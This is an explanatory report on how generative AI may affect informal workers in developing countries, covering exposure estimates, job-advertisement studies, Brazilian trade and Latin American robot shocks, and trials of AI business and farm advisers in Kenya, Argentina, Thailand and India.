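Garg and colleagues find a similar gap. In low-income countries, 43.2 percent of the tasks they assessed are exposed to AI by American standards but not under local conditions, compared with 6.7 percent in high-income countries.

### The internet gap

Workers need an internet connection to benefit from AI tools. *Disruption without Dividend* examines internet access in 49 countries, where 441.8 million jobs are in Gradients 1 and 2. The workers in 66.9 million of those jobs (15.1 percent) have no internet access. The share without access is far higher in the poorest countries. Shop sales assistants make up 5.1 percent of workers in Guinea-Bissau, but only 4.3 percent of them are connected, compared with nearly all in Poland. In Mali, 12 percent of jobs are exposed but only a tenth of the workers in them have access, so about 1.2 percent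 of all workers could use the technology in an exposed job.

These estimates are rough. The West African surveys date from 2021 and record whether the household has internet. For India, Bangladesh and 16 other countries, the researchers had to predict access from age, education, occupation and other characteristics, using a model that was right 83 percent of the time where they could check it. The World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, which summarises a separate study of 25 countries, reports that a lack of electricity also limits exposure.

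People whose jobs are at risk are more likely to have internet access. In low-income countries, 13.2 percent of graduates are in Gradients 3 and 4, and 72 percent of those graduates are already online. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poor countries could feel the losses from AI before the gains. They also warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which the office jobs that once brought many women into paid work in rich countries never appear in large numbers elsewhere. Informal workers would then have fewer formal jobs to move into.

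Informal workers without internet access cannot use AI tools, but they can still lose work when other people use them. A letter-writer who is offline, for example, can lose her trade if her customers have internet access.

### Formal and informal jobs in Latin America

An informal secretary has the same exposure score as a formal one because the index takes no account of contracts. Exposure differs between formal and informal workers because they tend to do different jobs. *Buffer or Bottleneck* (Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta, 2024) used household surveys and the ILO's older 2023 index to estimate that generative AI could affect 30 to 40 percent of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean, depending on the country. It estimated that 2 to 5 percent of all jobs were open to automation and 8 to 12 percent to augmentation, where AI helps the worker. Another 14 to 21 percent could be either automated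 or augmented.

Formal jobs were more exposed to AI than informal ones. Exposure was also higher for urban jobs and jobs that need more education. The World Bank's *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean* adds that jobs likely to benefit from AI are also more common in the formal sector. Informal workers in the region are therefore less likely to lose their work to AI directly, and less likely to benefit from it.

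Lack of access held back nearly half of the jobs that could gain, or about 17 million. This share is much larger than the 15.1 percent in the later study, partly because the earlier study measured access by whether people used a computer at work instead of whether they had internet. A phone-based tool might reach many of the people the earlier study counted as lacking access.

In low-income countries, fewer than 3 percent of all jobs are in Gradients 3 and 4, and nearly nine in ten workers are informal. Even if all of those exposed jobs were informal, they would make up no more than about 3.5 percent of informal jobs. The true share is probably much smaller, because many of the exposed jobs are in formal offices.

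Garg and colleagues find that in countries where more work is informal, a smaller share of tasks is exposed to AI, but a larger share of those exposed tasks is open only to replacement. Among countries with similar incomes, the second pattern reverses, so poverty, or something that goes with it, seems to explain the original pattern better than informality does.

### What exposure leaves out

Exposure to AI is a poor guide to how much people use it. The World Bank estimates that exposure is about three times higher in rich countries than in low-income ones, but internet users in rich countries are 36 times more likely to use ChatGPT.

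Whether a job is automated also depends on cost and customers' preferences. Gmyrek, Berg and their co-authors call their totals an upper limit, because power cuts, slow connections, prices and weak digital skills hold back adoption. They also doubt that many viewers want a computer-generated newsreader. A market customer may likewise prefer a trader who sells to her on credit. In the *Global Automation Atlas*, reliance on trust and local knowledge is a common reason for judging a task hard to automate in one country but not in another.

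The scores are also becoming outdated because they describe generative AI at the start of 2025, before agents could reliably complete whole pieces of office work. Better technology does not always raise scores. The average across occupations fell from 0.30 in 2023 to 0.29 in 2025, although scores for web developers and some finance jobs rose. Clerks' scores fell because two years of experience had shown that tasks such as taking minutes and scheduling, some of which had scored 0.9, still needed considerable human effort. Today's agents may have made those lower scores out of date.

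### If AI spreads to manual work

The World Bank projects its moderate and advanced scenarios for 2035 from the same scores, starting with a ranking of occupations by current exposure. Of the occupations not yet exposed, 78 percent remain unexposed after ten years in the moderate scenario and 35 percent in the advanced one. If high-skill services also grow as they did in today's rich countries, the moderate estimate of exposure in developing countries rises from 25 percent of employment to just above 30 percent.

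The ranking is a weak guide to which jobs robots would automate first. Dieticians, chemists and senior officials, whose work is mostly on paper, rank just below the exposed group, but a breakthrough in robotics would more likely reach warehouse packers and farmhands first. The advanced scenario gives a sense of how many workers could be affected, but not of which occupations would be affected first.

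The evidence so far suggests that robots are making slow progress where wages are low. Garg and colleagues estimate that machines doing physical work account for about 5 percent of exposed tasks in low-income countries and 25 percent in high-income ones. Countries with more of this exposure in manufacturing also have more industrial robots per worker. Earlier forecasts for clothing factories were wrong because forecasters underestimated how hard it is for a machine to stitch soft fabric, according to work by de Mattos and colleagues that the ILO team cites.

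### When a machine costs less than a worker

A machine undercuts a worker when its cost per hour is lower than the cost of paying people to do the same amount of work:

(P × k + M) ÷ H + E < w × q

P is the purchase price, k turns it into equal yearly payments with interest, M is yearly maintenance, H is hours of use per year, and E is electricity per hour. On the other side, w is the worker's hourly pay and q is the number of workers whose output the machine matches.

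In this illustrative example, a robot costs $20,000, lasts five years and needs repairs worth 10 percent of its price each year. The buyer borrows at 15 percent interest, so k, the yearly loan repayment as a share of the price, is about 0.298. If the robot works 2,500 hours a year and uses 10 cents of electricity an hour, it costs about $3.29 an hour. A labourer who earns $5 for an eight-hour day costs about 63 cents an hour, so the robot would have to do the work of more than five labourers to pay for itself.

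The same equation gives the highest price at which a robot that replaces one worker would be worth buying.

| Situation | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|
| Worker earns $5 a day | $3,300 |
| Worker's pay falls to $4 a day | $2,500 |
| Worker earns $5 a day, buyer borrows at 40 percent | $2,200 |
| Worker earns $5 a day, but there are only two hours of work a day for the robot | $800 |
| Worker earns $5 a day, robot runs 20 hours a day | $8,200 |
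| Worker earns $20 an hour | $125,000 |

The tasks in a small workshop are often too short and varied to keep a machine in use, and the owner may pay high interest to borrow. A hire company could avoid both problems by moving one machine between many customers, so a robot may reach a building site or a harvest well before anyone working there could afford to buy it. If workers accept lower pay to stay cheaper than the machine, they keep their jobs but lose income, which a count of jobs lost would not include.

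Low pay gives informal workers almost no protection against competition from software. At the price given earlier of $0.07 per million tokens, software can write a 1,000-token letter for less than a hundredth of a cent. The letter-writer outside the courthouse cannot match that price at any wage. She can still earn a living from people who have no phone, who cannot read what the software writes, or who want help from someone who knows which clerk should get the letter.

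## Hiring data and earlier shocks to formal jobs

Employers can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone, so job advertisements are an early sign of whether AI is replacing people in exposed jobs. Nearly all the advertisements that researchers can count are for formal work, but they matter to informal workers because someone who cannot find a formal job usually has to find other work. Studies of earlier shocks, such as tariff cuts and factory robots, give some idea of how often that other work is informal.

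### Job advertisements since ChatGPT

The widest study so far is *Who Takes the Hit?* by Huang, Yu and colleagues, which AMRO (2026), a regional economic research office in Asia, summarises. It covers 555 million online job advertisements in 84 countries from early 2021 to mid-2025. The researchers split occupations into two halves by how easily generative AI could replace the people in them, then compared how advertising changed in each half after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This difference-in-differences design assumes that advertising in the two halves would have changed in parallel without ChatGPT.

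In high-income countries, advertisements for the more replaceable half fell by an average of 5.8 percent relative to the rest, and the gap widened over time. In low- and middle-income countries the fall was much smaller and not statistically significant, so it could be chance. The effect was larger in richer countries and, among countries with similar incomes, in those where people used generative AI more, had more schooling and spoke better English, and where the economy specialised in exporting digital services. India and the Philippines match that description better than most developing countries, so an average across developing countries could hide losses in these two.

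Timing may also explain part of the gap. In *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, Liu, Wang and Yu applied the same approach to 285 million US advertisements and found an average fall of 12 percent. The fall grew from 6 percent in the first year to 18 percent by the third. Countries that adopt AI later may be at an earlier point on the same path.

It is hard to be sure that ChatGPT caused these falls. When it came out, interest rates were rising in many countries and software companies were cutting back after a pandemic hiring boom. Huang and colleagues allowed for how sensitive each occupation was to monetary policy, but that addresses only part of the problem. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that these jobs were already getting worse before its release.

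The World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025) analyses 28 million job advertisements in South Asia from 2020 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, monthly advertisements fell by about 20 percent for the white-collar jobs that AI can do with the least human help, such as call-centre work and software development. There was no such fall for AI-exposed jobs that depend on personal contact or expert judgement, such as teaching and law.

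Call-centre advertisements dropped 24 percent relative to those for machine operators, according to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*. The number of call-centre advertisements need not have fallen, because the comparison would give the same 24 percent if they had risen by 10 percent while those for machine operators rose by 45 percent.

The World Bank has also published a much smaller figure for the region, a fall of 1.6 percent across about 196,000 firms. This is the estimated effect of a typical difference in AI exposure, from the 25th percentile to the 75th, not the fall in all hiring. The 20 percent figure is for the most exposed jobs.

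Total hiring in India was still strong in 2025. The Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, found that job advertisements in India were 69 percent above their pre-pandemic level at the end of September. Advertisements had fallen in more than 90 percent of occupations over the previous three months, but AI probably doesn't explain most of that decline, because those in security and public safety fell by 20.9 percent while those for software developers rose slightly.

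The World Bank reports job losses from generative AI in China between 2018 and 2024, mostly in large, rich cities and in jobs that are entry-level, well paid or held by highly educated people. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), a study of a big Chinese job platform found that vacancies shifted after ChatGPT's release towards work that calls for creativity, problem solving or research. This shift does little to help school-leavers looking for a first office job.

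### Call centres and outsourcing

India's IT and outsourcing industry had 5.4 million jobs in 2023 and produced 7.5 percent of national income, according to the World Bank. Only around one Indian worker in a hundred holds one of these jobs, but they are some of the better formal jobs open to young people with moderate education. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology similarly provided 2 percent of jobs and 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019.

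The presentation *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge, 2026) shows that South Asian outsourcing firms adopted AI quickly and slowed their hiring while India's service exports surged. Younger workers with upper-middle skills lost out. The exports may have grown for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, the pattern casts some doubt on the idea that growing formal industries will draw people out of informal work, because this industry sold more abroad while advertising fewer jobs.

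Ownership also seems to affect hiring. Hiring in South Asia slowed more at the local branches of foreign multinationals than at purely local firms. A multinational that has automated a task can easily move the remaining work to another country, and local firms have been slower to adopt AI.

Evidence from call centres is more encouraging for people who already work there. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, describes a study of 5,179 customer-service agents at a large software firm, 83 percent of them outside the United States. With an AI assistant, agents resolved 14 percent more problems on average, and novice and low-skilled agents resolved 34 percent more. Agents were also less likely to leave.

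The same gain could reduce hiring. If the number of customer problems stayed the same and each agent resolved 14 percent more, employers would need about 12 percent fewer agents. Lower costs might bring in more business, and an employer who can train novices quickly has less reason to require experience. But AI that handles the whole call, unlike an assistant, does not need a human agent, and the advertisement data stop in mid-2025, when such systems were much weaker than they are now.

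### What advertisements miss

Job advertisements miss much informal work. Market traders work for themselves, families often find maids through relatives, and foremen may pick labourers from a group waiting at the roadside. The South Asian advertisements are mostly for white-collar jobs in Indian cities, so they are a poor guide even to formal factory work.

Advertisements also measure openings, and provide little information about pay or how many people have jobs. If a registered firm began hiring off the books, it might stop advertising online, and the data would look as if AI had taken the jobs.

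Job advertisements miss a large share of the exposed workforce. Using a broader definition of exposure than the ILO's, the World Bank classes 60 percent of formal workers in South Asia as exposed to AI, but only 17 percent of informal workers. Because 90 percent of the region's workers are informal, these figures imply that informal workers hold about seven in ten of the exposed jobs. AI could transform most of those jobs without changing the number of advertisements.

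### How the loss of formal jobs would spread

People who lose formal jobs, or never get one, may start competing with informal workers. The effect depends on the size of the formal sector. Suppose AI removes one formal job in ten and everyone who loses out turns to informal work. In a country where 90 percent of workers are informal, the informal workforce grows by about 1 percent. Where only 40 percent are informal, it grows by 15 percent. In the dual labour market model of Montes-Rojas and colleagues, with formal spending unchanged, informal earnings per hour would fall by about 1 percent in the first country and 13 percent in the second. This competition is therefore mainly a danger for middle-income countries and for cities with many offices, such as capitals.

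Informal workers would also lose customers. The World Bank's estimates imply that the South Asian jobs most at risk make up 7 percent of all jobs but bring in about 14 percent of earnings. They pay roughly twice the average, so losing one would remove about twice as much spending as losing an average job. Food sellers outside office blocks and the maids and drivers whom office workers employ would soon lose income. Some of the lost wages would reappear as profits or lower prices, though perhaps in another country.

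Young people would lose first jobs. In South Asia, workers aged 21 to 25 face the highest risk of replacement because they tend to do the tasks that need the least judgement. Men there are more exposed than women, but only because so few women have office jobs. The main harm to women would be jobs that are never created, the "white-collar bypass" that Gmyrek and colleagues warn about. A woman who sells vegetables because no bank was hiring would not appear in any count of layoffs.

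Formal jobs were scarce long before AI. The Center for Global Development expects 1.2 billion young people to reach working age over the next decade, and only about 420 million of them to find a job. Even a small reduction in formal hiring would add to that shortfall.

### What happened after Brazil opened to trade

Brazil cut its tariffs in the early 1990s, and some regions depended more than others on industries that lost a lot of protection. *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics*, by Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, uses this as a natural experiment. It follows individual workers through 25 years of formal employment records and compares similar people who lived in different regions just before the tariffs fell.

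Formal employment and pay kept falling for workers from the harder-hit regions relative to workers from other regions, and the gap remained 20 years after the reform began. Some workers moved into formal jobs in industries that do not compete with imports. Many people in the harder-hit regions had no work in the medium run and later found it in the informal sector. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak attribute the long delay to slow adjustment in regional employment and the number of firms.

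Soon after Brazil's reform, the effect was mostly joblessness, and the rise in informal work came later. The advertisement studies cover less than three years after ChatGPT, so even a large effect of AI on informal work might not have appeared yet.

*The impact of Robots in Latin America* (Brambilla, César and colleagues, 2023) summarises trade studies that found similar effects in other countries. In Argentina, informality rose first in the industries that faced new competition and later in other industries. In Chile, competition from China reduced the employment and pay of unskilled workers and increased informality. Within Brazil, total employment fell more in regions where the authorities enforced labour law more strictly, which suggests that informal work kept some people in work.

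The World Bank review *The Distributional Impacts of Trade* cites work by Bosch, Goñi and Maloney, who found that rising labour costs and less flexible rules did much more than trade to increase informality in Brazil between 1983 and 2002. Tariff cuts may still explain why some regions did worse than others, even if they don't explain most of the national rise.

Trade can also move workers into formal jobs. McCaig and Pavcnik found that after Vietnam signed a trade agreement with the United States, workers in the industries that gained most moved from informal to formal manufacturing. The model by Dix-Carneiro and colleagues helps explain why. Small, unproductive firms escape many taxes and rules, so they keep workers whom larger firms could use better. Freer trade moves some of those workers to the larger firms, so a country with a big informal sector gains more from it. AI could bring a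 similar gain if it helped productive firms expand and hire, as Vietnam's exporters did. So far, though, India's outsourcing firms have expanded while hiring more slowly.

### Robots in Latin America

Industrial robots are a closer parallel to AI than tariffs are, because robots do the work themselves. Brambilla and colleagues studied the effect of robots in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico from 2004 to 2016. Over that period, the number of robots rose from 2,500 to 20,000 in Mexico, from 200 to more than 10,000 in Brazil, and from almost none to 2,000 in Argentina.

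Nobody records how many robots each district has, so the researchers estimated it. They took the number of robots per thousand workers in each industry nationally and averaged it across industries, weighting each industry by its initial share of the district's jobs. If 4 percent of a district's workers initially made cars, and the car industry had 10 robots per thousand workers, car making would add 0.4 robots per thousand workers to the district's estimate.

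Firms might buy robots because local labour is scarce or expensive, which would make it hard to separate cause from effect. The study therefore used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to isolate the growth in robot use that came from better and cheaper technology.

An extra 0.027 robots per thousand workers, the average yearly increase, raised unemployment by 0.10 percentage points and informality by 0.23 points relative to less exposed districts. Informality here is the share of employees without a pension, which excludes the self-employed. Robots mainly replaced formal employees, and young and semi-skilled workers were the most likely to end up in informal jobs or self-employment. Robots had almost no effect on the employment of older and highly skilled workers.

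By 2016, the most exposed quarter of Mexico's districts had about 0.5 more robots per thousand workers than the least exposed quarter. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of robots, these extra robots would have raised informality among employees in the more exposed districts by about 4 percentage points.

That estimate may be too high. It implies that, for every million workers, 27 more robots put about 1,000 more people out of work, and nearly 40 people per robot is hard to believe. Industries that bought robots were probably buying other labour-saving machinery too, and the European comparison would not remove the effect of that machinery if factories in both places were modernising in the same way. The results still held up when the researchers left out the car industry and the years of the financial crisis. They are good evidence that factory automation pushed people towards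 informal work, but weaker evidence of how many people each robot displaced.

Developing countries can also lose work if factories in rich countries use robots to make goods that the rich countries used to import. Brambilla and colleagues cite separate studies of this by Faber, Artuc and colleagues, and Kugler and colleagues. Such job loss is the closest factory equivalent to an American company replacing an Indian call centre with software, because in both cases the jobs disappear in a different country from the one where the technology is installed.

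### How far these shocks are a guide to AI

Brazilians who lost jobs to imports could look for formal work in shops, offices and other services that did not compete with foreign goods. AI threatens many of those jobs, and could do so in every city at once. It could also spread faster than robots did in Mexico, which took 12 years to install them, because a firm can give its whole staff a chatbot in a week.

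Tariffs and robots mostly hurt workers with little or moderate education. Generative AI also affects more educated workers, such as accountants and programmers, who are more likely to have savings or parents who can support them while they wait for another formal job. In parts of the Middle East and North Africa, youth unemployment is already above 25 percent and concentrated among educated people. A fall in office hiring there might mostly add to graduate unemployment for several years, with few graduates becoming street traders.

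The regional studies of trade and robots also cannot show what happened to the country as a whole, because they compare places that a shock hit hard with places that it hit less. In the robot study, labour markets improved over the period in most of the Latin American districts, but they improved less in districts with more robots. If AI affected every region equally, this method would find nothing, however large the national effect.

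The comparison is useful because the studies test what people do when formal work disappears and few of them can claim unemployment insurance, which is the step that matters most here. Their response should depend more on what other work is available than on whether a tariff, a robot or a chatbot caused the loss. The results from Brazil, Argentina and Chile agree with each other and with those for robots.

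The Center for Global Development suggests that economies may absorb AI as they absorbed earlier technology. The number of bank tellers in the United States kept rising for two decades after cash machines arrived, and forecasts that the country would lose 30 to 40 million service jobs to offshoring proved far too high. The think tank also expects slower change in developing countries, where firms adopt AI later and automation costs more compared with labour.

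That is reasonable for robots but much less so for software, which can cost less than even very low-paid workers. The American examples also come from an economy with plenty of other formal jobs. A former clerk in Accra or Dhaka has fewer, and so is more likely to end up in informal work. The earlier shocks are a fair guide to this move into informal work and to the delay of several years before it shows up, but not to the number of people involved. They would be a much worse guide if AI and robots took over manual work as well, because machines could then also be doing the sewing and deliveries that a former clerk might turn to.

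## Trials of AI tools with small businesses and farmers

If AI reduces formal hiring, more people will have to make a living selling food, clothes or repairs. AI tools on their phones could help them earn more. Researchers can test such tools with randomised trials, giving a tool to some people by lot and comparing them with people who did not get it. One of the trials closest to informal work ran in Kenya in 2023.

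### A business adviser on WhatsApp

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024) tested an AI adviser with 640 small business owners across Kenya. About 3 percent were tailors, and others ran food stalls, clothes shops, poultry farms and internet cafés. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the sample to about $340 near the top.

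The trial randomly assigned 322 owners to get the adviser and 318 to get links to business training guides from the ILO, so that both groups received some help and neither had more reason to report better results. Owners seem to have ignored the guides, as hardly anyone mentioned them when describing changes to the business.

The adviser ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and owners wrote to it on WhatsApp. Its instructions were to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources, avoid costly ideas, and answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. Owners could type a number to read more about a suggestion. The service was free and unlimited, and the researchers sent regular reminders to use it.

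The researchers surveyed owners four times over about two and a half months, asking for their sales and profits in the past week and month. They combined the answers into a single index of performance. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on this index.

Before the trial began, the researchers planned to compare owners whose businesses were performing above or below the median at the start. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the weaker half did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser than similar owners without it, while the stronger half may have done over 15 percent better. The gain is less certain because it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. In one passage, the World Bank describes the adviser as successful except with less profitable businesses, which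 is too generous because those businesses did worse with it.

### What owners asked and what they did

The figures from Otis and colleagues on these conversations do not support the obvious explanation that stronger owners asked better questions.

| | Weaker half | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who asked the adviser anything | 90% | 86% |
| Average messages from those who did | 18.7 | 15.5 |
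| Suggestions received (median) | 15 | 15 |
| Effect on share reporting discounts or advertising | +12 points | −5 points (could be chance) |
| Effect on share mentioning the AI adviser | +2 points (could be chance) | +10 points |
| Effect on sales and profits | nearly −10% | over +15% |

The weaker and stronger halves of the owners also asked about similar things. A program trained to guess an owner's half from the questions they asked did no better than chance.

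The difference was in what owners did next. Weaker owners with the adviser were more likely to cut prices or advertise, while stronger owners described changes that suited their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts.

Price cuts are easy to make but often expensive. Suppose a trader buys T-shirts for 400 shillings and sells them for 500. A 10 percent discount halves her profit on each shirt from 100 shillings to 50, so she has to sell twice as many to earn the same amount. If the stall next door also cuts its prices, she probably won't sell that many.

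Two conversations show how differently owners could use the same tool. A milk seller in the weaker half had lost customers after a supplier raised prices. The adviser proposed smaller quantities and bulk discounts, and later suggested adding products such as yoghurt and cheese. The seller could not find a reliable supplier, customers disliked the new products, and the yoghurt failed. The adviser then suggested making cheese. A fast-food owner in the stronger half, who sold beside a minibus terminus, argued against a more distinctive menu because it would cost more than customers could pay and passengers passing through were unreliable judges of it. After trying one special meal with fair results, the owner asked whether to replace the whole menu, and the adviser recommended adding dishes one at a time.

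This explanation fits the evidence, but the researchers worked it out after seeing the results. They found no clear pattern on the questions they had prepared in advance, which covered topics such as record-keeping, time management and innovation. Two and a half months is also a short time to judge a new product or advertising campaign, which costs money at the start and may pay off later.

The owners were not typical informal workers. The median owner was 26, had been in business for a year and had finished college, and more than a third of the sample already used ChatGPT every week. The researchers recruited the owners through Facebook and did not compare registered businesses with unregistered ones. A vendor with a few years of primary school might find it even harder to tell good suggestions from bad, but the trial included too few such people to test this.

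David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the adviser costs only a few dollars per user to run and that human coaches could help owners choose among its suggestions. Some later evidence supports adding guidance. The World Bank describes a study in which start-ups in a support programme learned how other firms had used AI successfully. Their use of AI rose by 44 percent and their revenue almost doubled. Start-ups on such programmes have far more room to grow than a market stall, so their revenue gain does not indicate how much a vendor might gain.

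### An office task in Argentina

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern in an experiment in Argentina, described in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026). In late 2025, they recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45. They classed the 654 who had completed more than half of a university or technical course as more educated. The other 520 had finished high school but had completed half or less of such a course, or none.

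Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss, worked through several pieces of information about a business problem, and wrote a reply with a diagnosis and a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the same screen. The exercise took about 21 minutes, and participants could earn up to about $18 in supermarket gift cards for performing well.

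Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group, and with AI the gap was about a quarter of that, at 0.139. If scores followed a bell curve and their spread stayed the same, a typical person in the more educated group would have outscored about 71 percent of the less educated group without AI and about 56 percent with it. Scores rose with AI by 1.242 standard deviations in the less educated group and 0.834 in the more educated group.

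Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked everyone further questions about the problem. Less educated participants who had used AI did slightly better than less educated participants who had not, by about 0.17 standard deviations, but were still 0.20 behind the more educated participants who had used it. Using the tool did not appear to make anyone worse at the task within a few minutes, but a test this short cannot show what happens to a trader who has relied on AI for a year.

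### Why the results differ

The Argentine problem came with the information needed to solve it, and people could use AI to write the whole answer. Graders, not customers, judged the text. A Kenyan trader's problem depended on things that nobody had written down, such as what the next stall charged or which customers paid their debts, and the AI adviser knew only what owners typed. It offered several ideas of mixed quality and left the choice to the owners, who lost money if they chose badly.

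The two studies also grouped people differently, Cruces and colleagues by education and the Kenyan trial by earlier business results. More than half of the Kenyan owners had completed college and would have been in the more educated group in the Argentine study. AI could therefore narrow the gap between graduates and non-graduates at writing reports while widening the gap between good and bad shopkeepers.

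The Argentine result and the large gain that novice call-centre agents made with an AI assistant are the better guides to how AI would help a tailor write a quotation or reply to a customer in another language. The Kenyan result is more relevant to whether her income would rise, because it is based on the sales and profits of real businesses, and an informal worker's income depends on many decisions that don't involve writing.

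More capable AI could make the Kenyan problem more like the Argentine one. A tool that read a trader's payment records, looked at photographs of the stock and asked about competitors before answering might suggest fewer bad ideas. An agent could also message a dozen dairies and compare their prices for the milk seller. It could not guarantee that the yoghurt would sell, but it could suggest testing demand with ten pots before ordering a hundred. Both trials used models far weaker than those of late 2026, and neither let the AI act for the user.

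A platform can also decide for its sellers whether to use AI. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised trials of AI in several parts of the selling process on a large international online retail platform. The effects on sales ranged from nothing detectable to a 16.3 percent rise, with no increase in returns and no fall in customer ratings. The gains depended on how much AI added to what the company already did. A market trader with no website or product descriptions might gain more from such tools, but only by selling online.

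### How many small businesses use AI

In the World Bank's survey of formal firms in six developing countries, 17 percent of those with 5 to 19 workers had recently used a chatbot, compared with 24 percent of US firms that size. The gap was much wider among larger firms, at 27 percent against 51 percent. Only 8 percent of the small firms in the six countries used AI agents or AI to automate a process.

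The survey left out nearly everyone in the informal sector. Of the firms it covered, the Nigerian ones with handwritten records are most like market stalls, but even they have staff and are on an official list.

The World Bank estimates that in April 2025, ChatGPT users made up 4.7 percent of internet users in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 percent in low-income countries. These figures, based on web traffic, include students and office staff as well as informal workers. They count internet connections, so one person with two devices may appear twice, and use has probably grown since. Even so, they are far lower than use in the Kenyan trial, whose young, educated business owners were already using ChatGPT in large numbers in 2023. Use among informal workers probably varies as much as their schooling does.

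Surveyed firms give lack of knowledge and high cost as their main reasons for not using AI. Firms with better management practices and higher output per worker are more likely to use it. If the same is true of informal businesses, those already doing well will tend to take up AI first, and the Kenyan trial suggests that they may also gain more from it.

### Thailand's assistant for small merchants

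Thailand has built an assistant called Nokrasip, or "whispering birds", into the mobile wallet apps that merchants already use to receive payments under government subsidy schemes. Finance Minister Ekniti Nitithanprapas said it helps nearly 1 million small merchants manage stock and work out profits, according to *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship* (Liu, 2026), a feature for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

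The number is large for a tool aimed at very small businesses, but it is the minister's own count. Liu does not report how often merchants use the assistant, or whether those who use it earn more than similar merchants who don't.

The design avoids some of the difficulties in Kenya. Merchants do not have to find or install a separate app, and working out the profit on a bag of rice is a problem with a right answer, unlike deciding whether to sell yoghurt. If the assistant has access to wallet payments, it also has some information about the business before the merchant asks a question. But those records would leave out cash sales, and a profit calculated from half of a stall's sales could be badly wrong. A trial would be fairly easy to run, since the government could switch the assistant on for some merchants a few months before others.

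### How AI farm advice works

Smallholder farmers have long relied on extension agents, the advisers whom governments send to villages, but there are too few agents. The UN's food agency recommends one for every 500 to 2,000 rural residents. In Nigeria, one agent may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers, according to the World Bank.

An AI service can answer a farmer's questions directly. If her maize has spots, she might record a question in her own language and attach a photograph. Software turns the speech into text and translates it if necessary. A search program then finds relevant passages in a library that farming experts have checked, and may add the local weather forecast or soil data. A language model writes an answer from this material, and other software translates it and reads it aloud. Giving the model retrieved passages, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation, makes it less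 likely to rely on what it learned in training.

This reduces mistakes but does not eliminate them. A wrong pesticide dose can destroy a crop or poison the person spraying it, and advice that is sound in Kenya's Rift Valley may do harm in Bihar, India. Developers try to provoke dangerous answers from the tools before release, and some services pass risky questions to a human expert.

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes an initiative in which five groups of organisations built early versions of such services in Kenya and Bihar. The research company 60 Decibels then surveyed more than 800 farmers who had tried them. The company also interviewed 450 Kenyan users of a similar service for its *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025). Surveys like these show whether farmers like a service and what they think it has done for them, but without a comparison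 group they cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of a good rainy season.

### What the farm trials measured

The best evidence comes from older and simpler phone services. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of one such service among 13,675 rice farmers in the Indian state of Odisha. The service improved farming practices, raised harvests modestly and reduced severe crop losses.

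The World Bank puts the benefits at 9 to 15 times the cost. The ratio is so high largely because phone advice of this kind can cost as little as 15 cents per farmer a year, compared with $30 to $35 for visits in person. If the ratio uses the same 15 cents, the average farmer gained roughly $1.35 to $2.25 a year, which is an excellent return for a government but too little to change a farming family's life.

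*Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, an opinion piece in Devex, reports more than 15 randomised trials of digital farm advice in eight countries. Overall, the tools improve yields, although text messages in India and training videos in Burkina Faso had little effect. Most of this advice was the same for large groups of farmers, and none of these examples involved a farmer asking a chatbot questions. AI could improve on this advice by tailoring its answers, but it could also make mistakes that a tested recording would not contain.

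Reported gains from the AI services themselves are much larger but much less reliable. Farmers who used Virtual Agronomist, which gives advice for individual plots in seven African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who did not use it. The World Bank warns that farmers who sign up may be more skilled, more willing to take risks or better able to afford fertiliser. Such farmers would probably have had higher yields than their neighbours even without the service.

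Other figures are counts of use. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reports that FarmerChat, the service in the Kenyan survey, has more than 1 million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil. The non-profit runs the service with models from OpenAI. Kisan e-Mitra, an Indian government chatbot, answered about 2.7 million questions in 186 days. Those questions were about income support payments, so they show that farmers will use a chatbot but are little evidence of whether it helps them farm.

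Abate (2025), *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered a trial of FarmerChat in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. Farmers in 150 villages get the app, those in another 150 see a short video meant to raise their ambitions, 150 get both and 150 get neither. The trial will measure farmers' knowledge, practices, harvests and income over two seasons, and is due to end in March 2027.

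*Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a trial that will test FarmerChat with the help of extension agents and run until January 2028. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (AEA RCT Registry) covers 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria. Every farmer in that study can use the tool, so the study cannot compare farmers with and without AI, but it can help show how to present risky advice. *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* (J-PAL), a Kenyan pilot that runs until January 2027, pairs AI advice with local rural entrepreneurs.

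### Phones, language and literacy

Many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone. To use the Kenyan AI business adviser, owners needed WhatsApp, an internet connection and to be comfortable writing. A voice service can work over an ordinary phone call, but farmers can't send a photograph of a diseased leaf that way.

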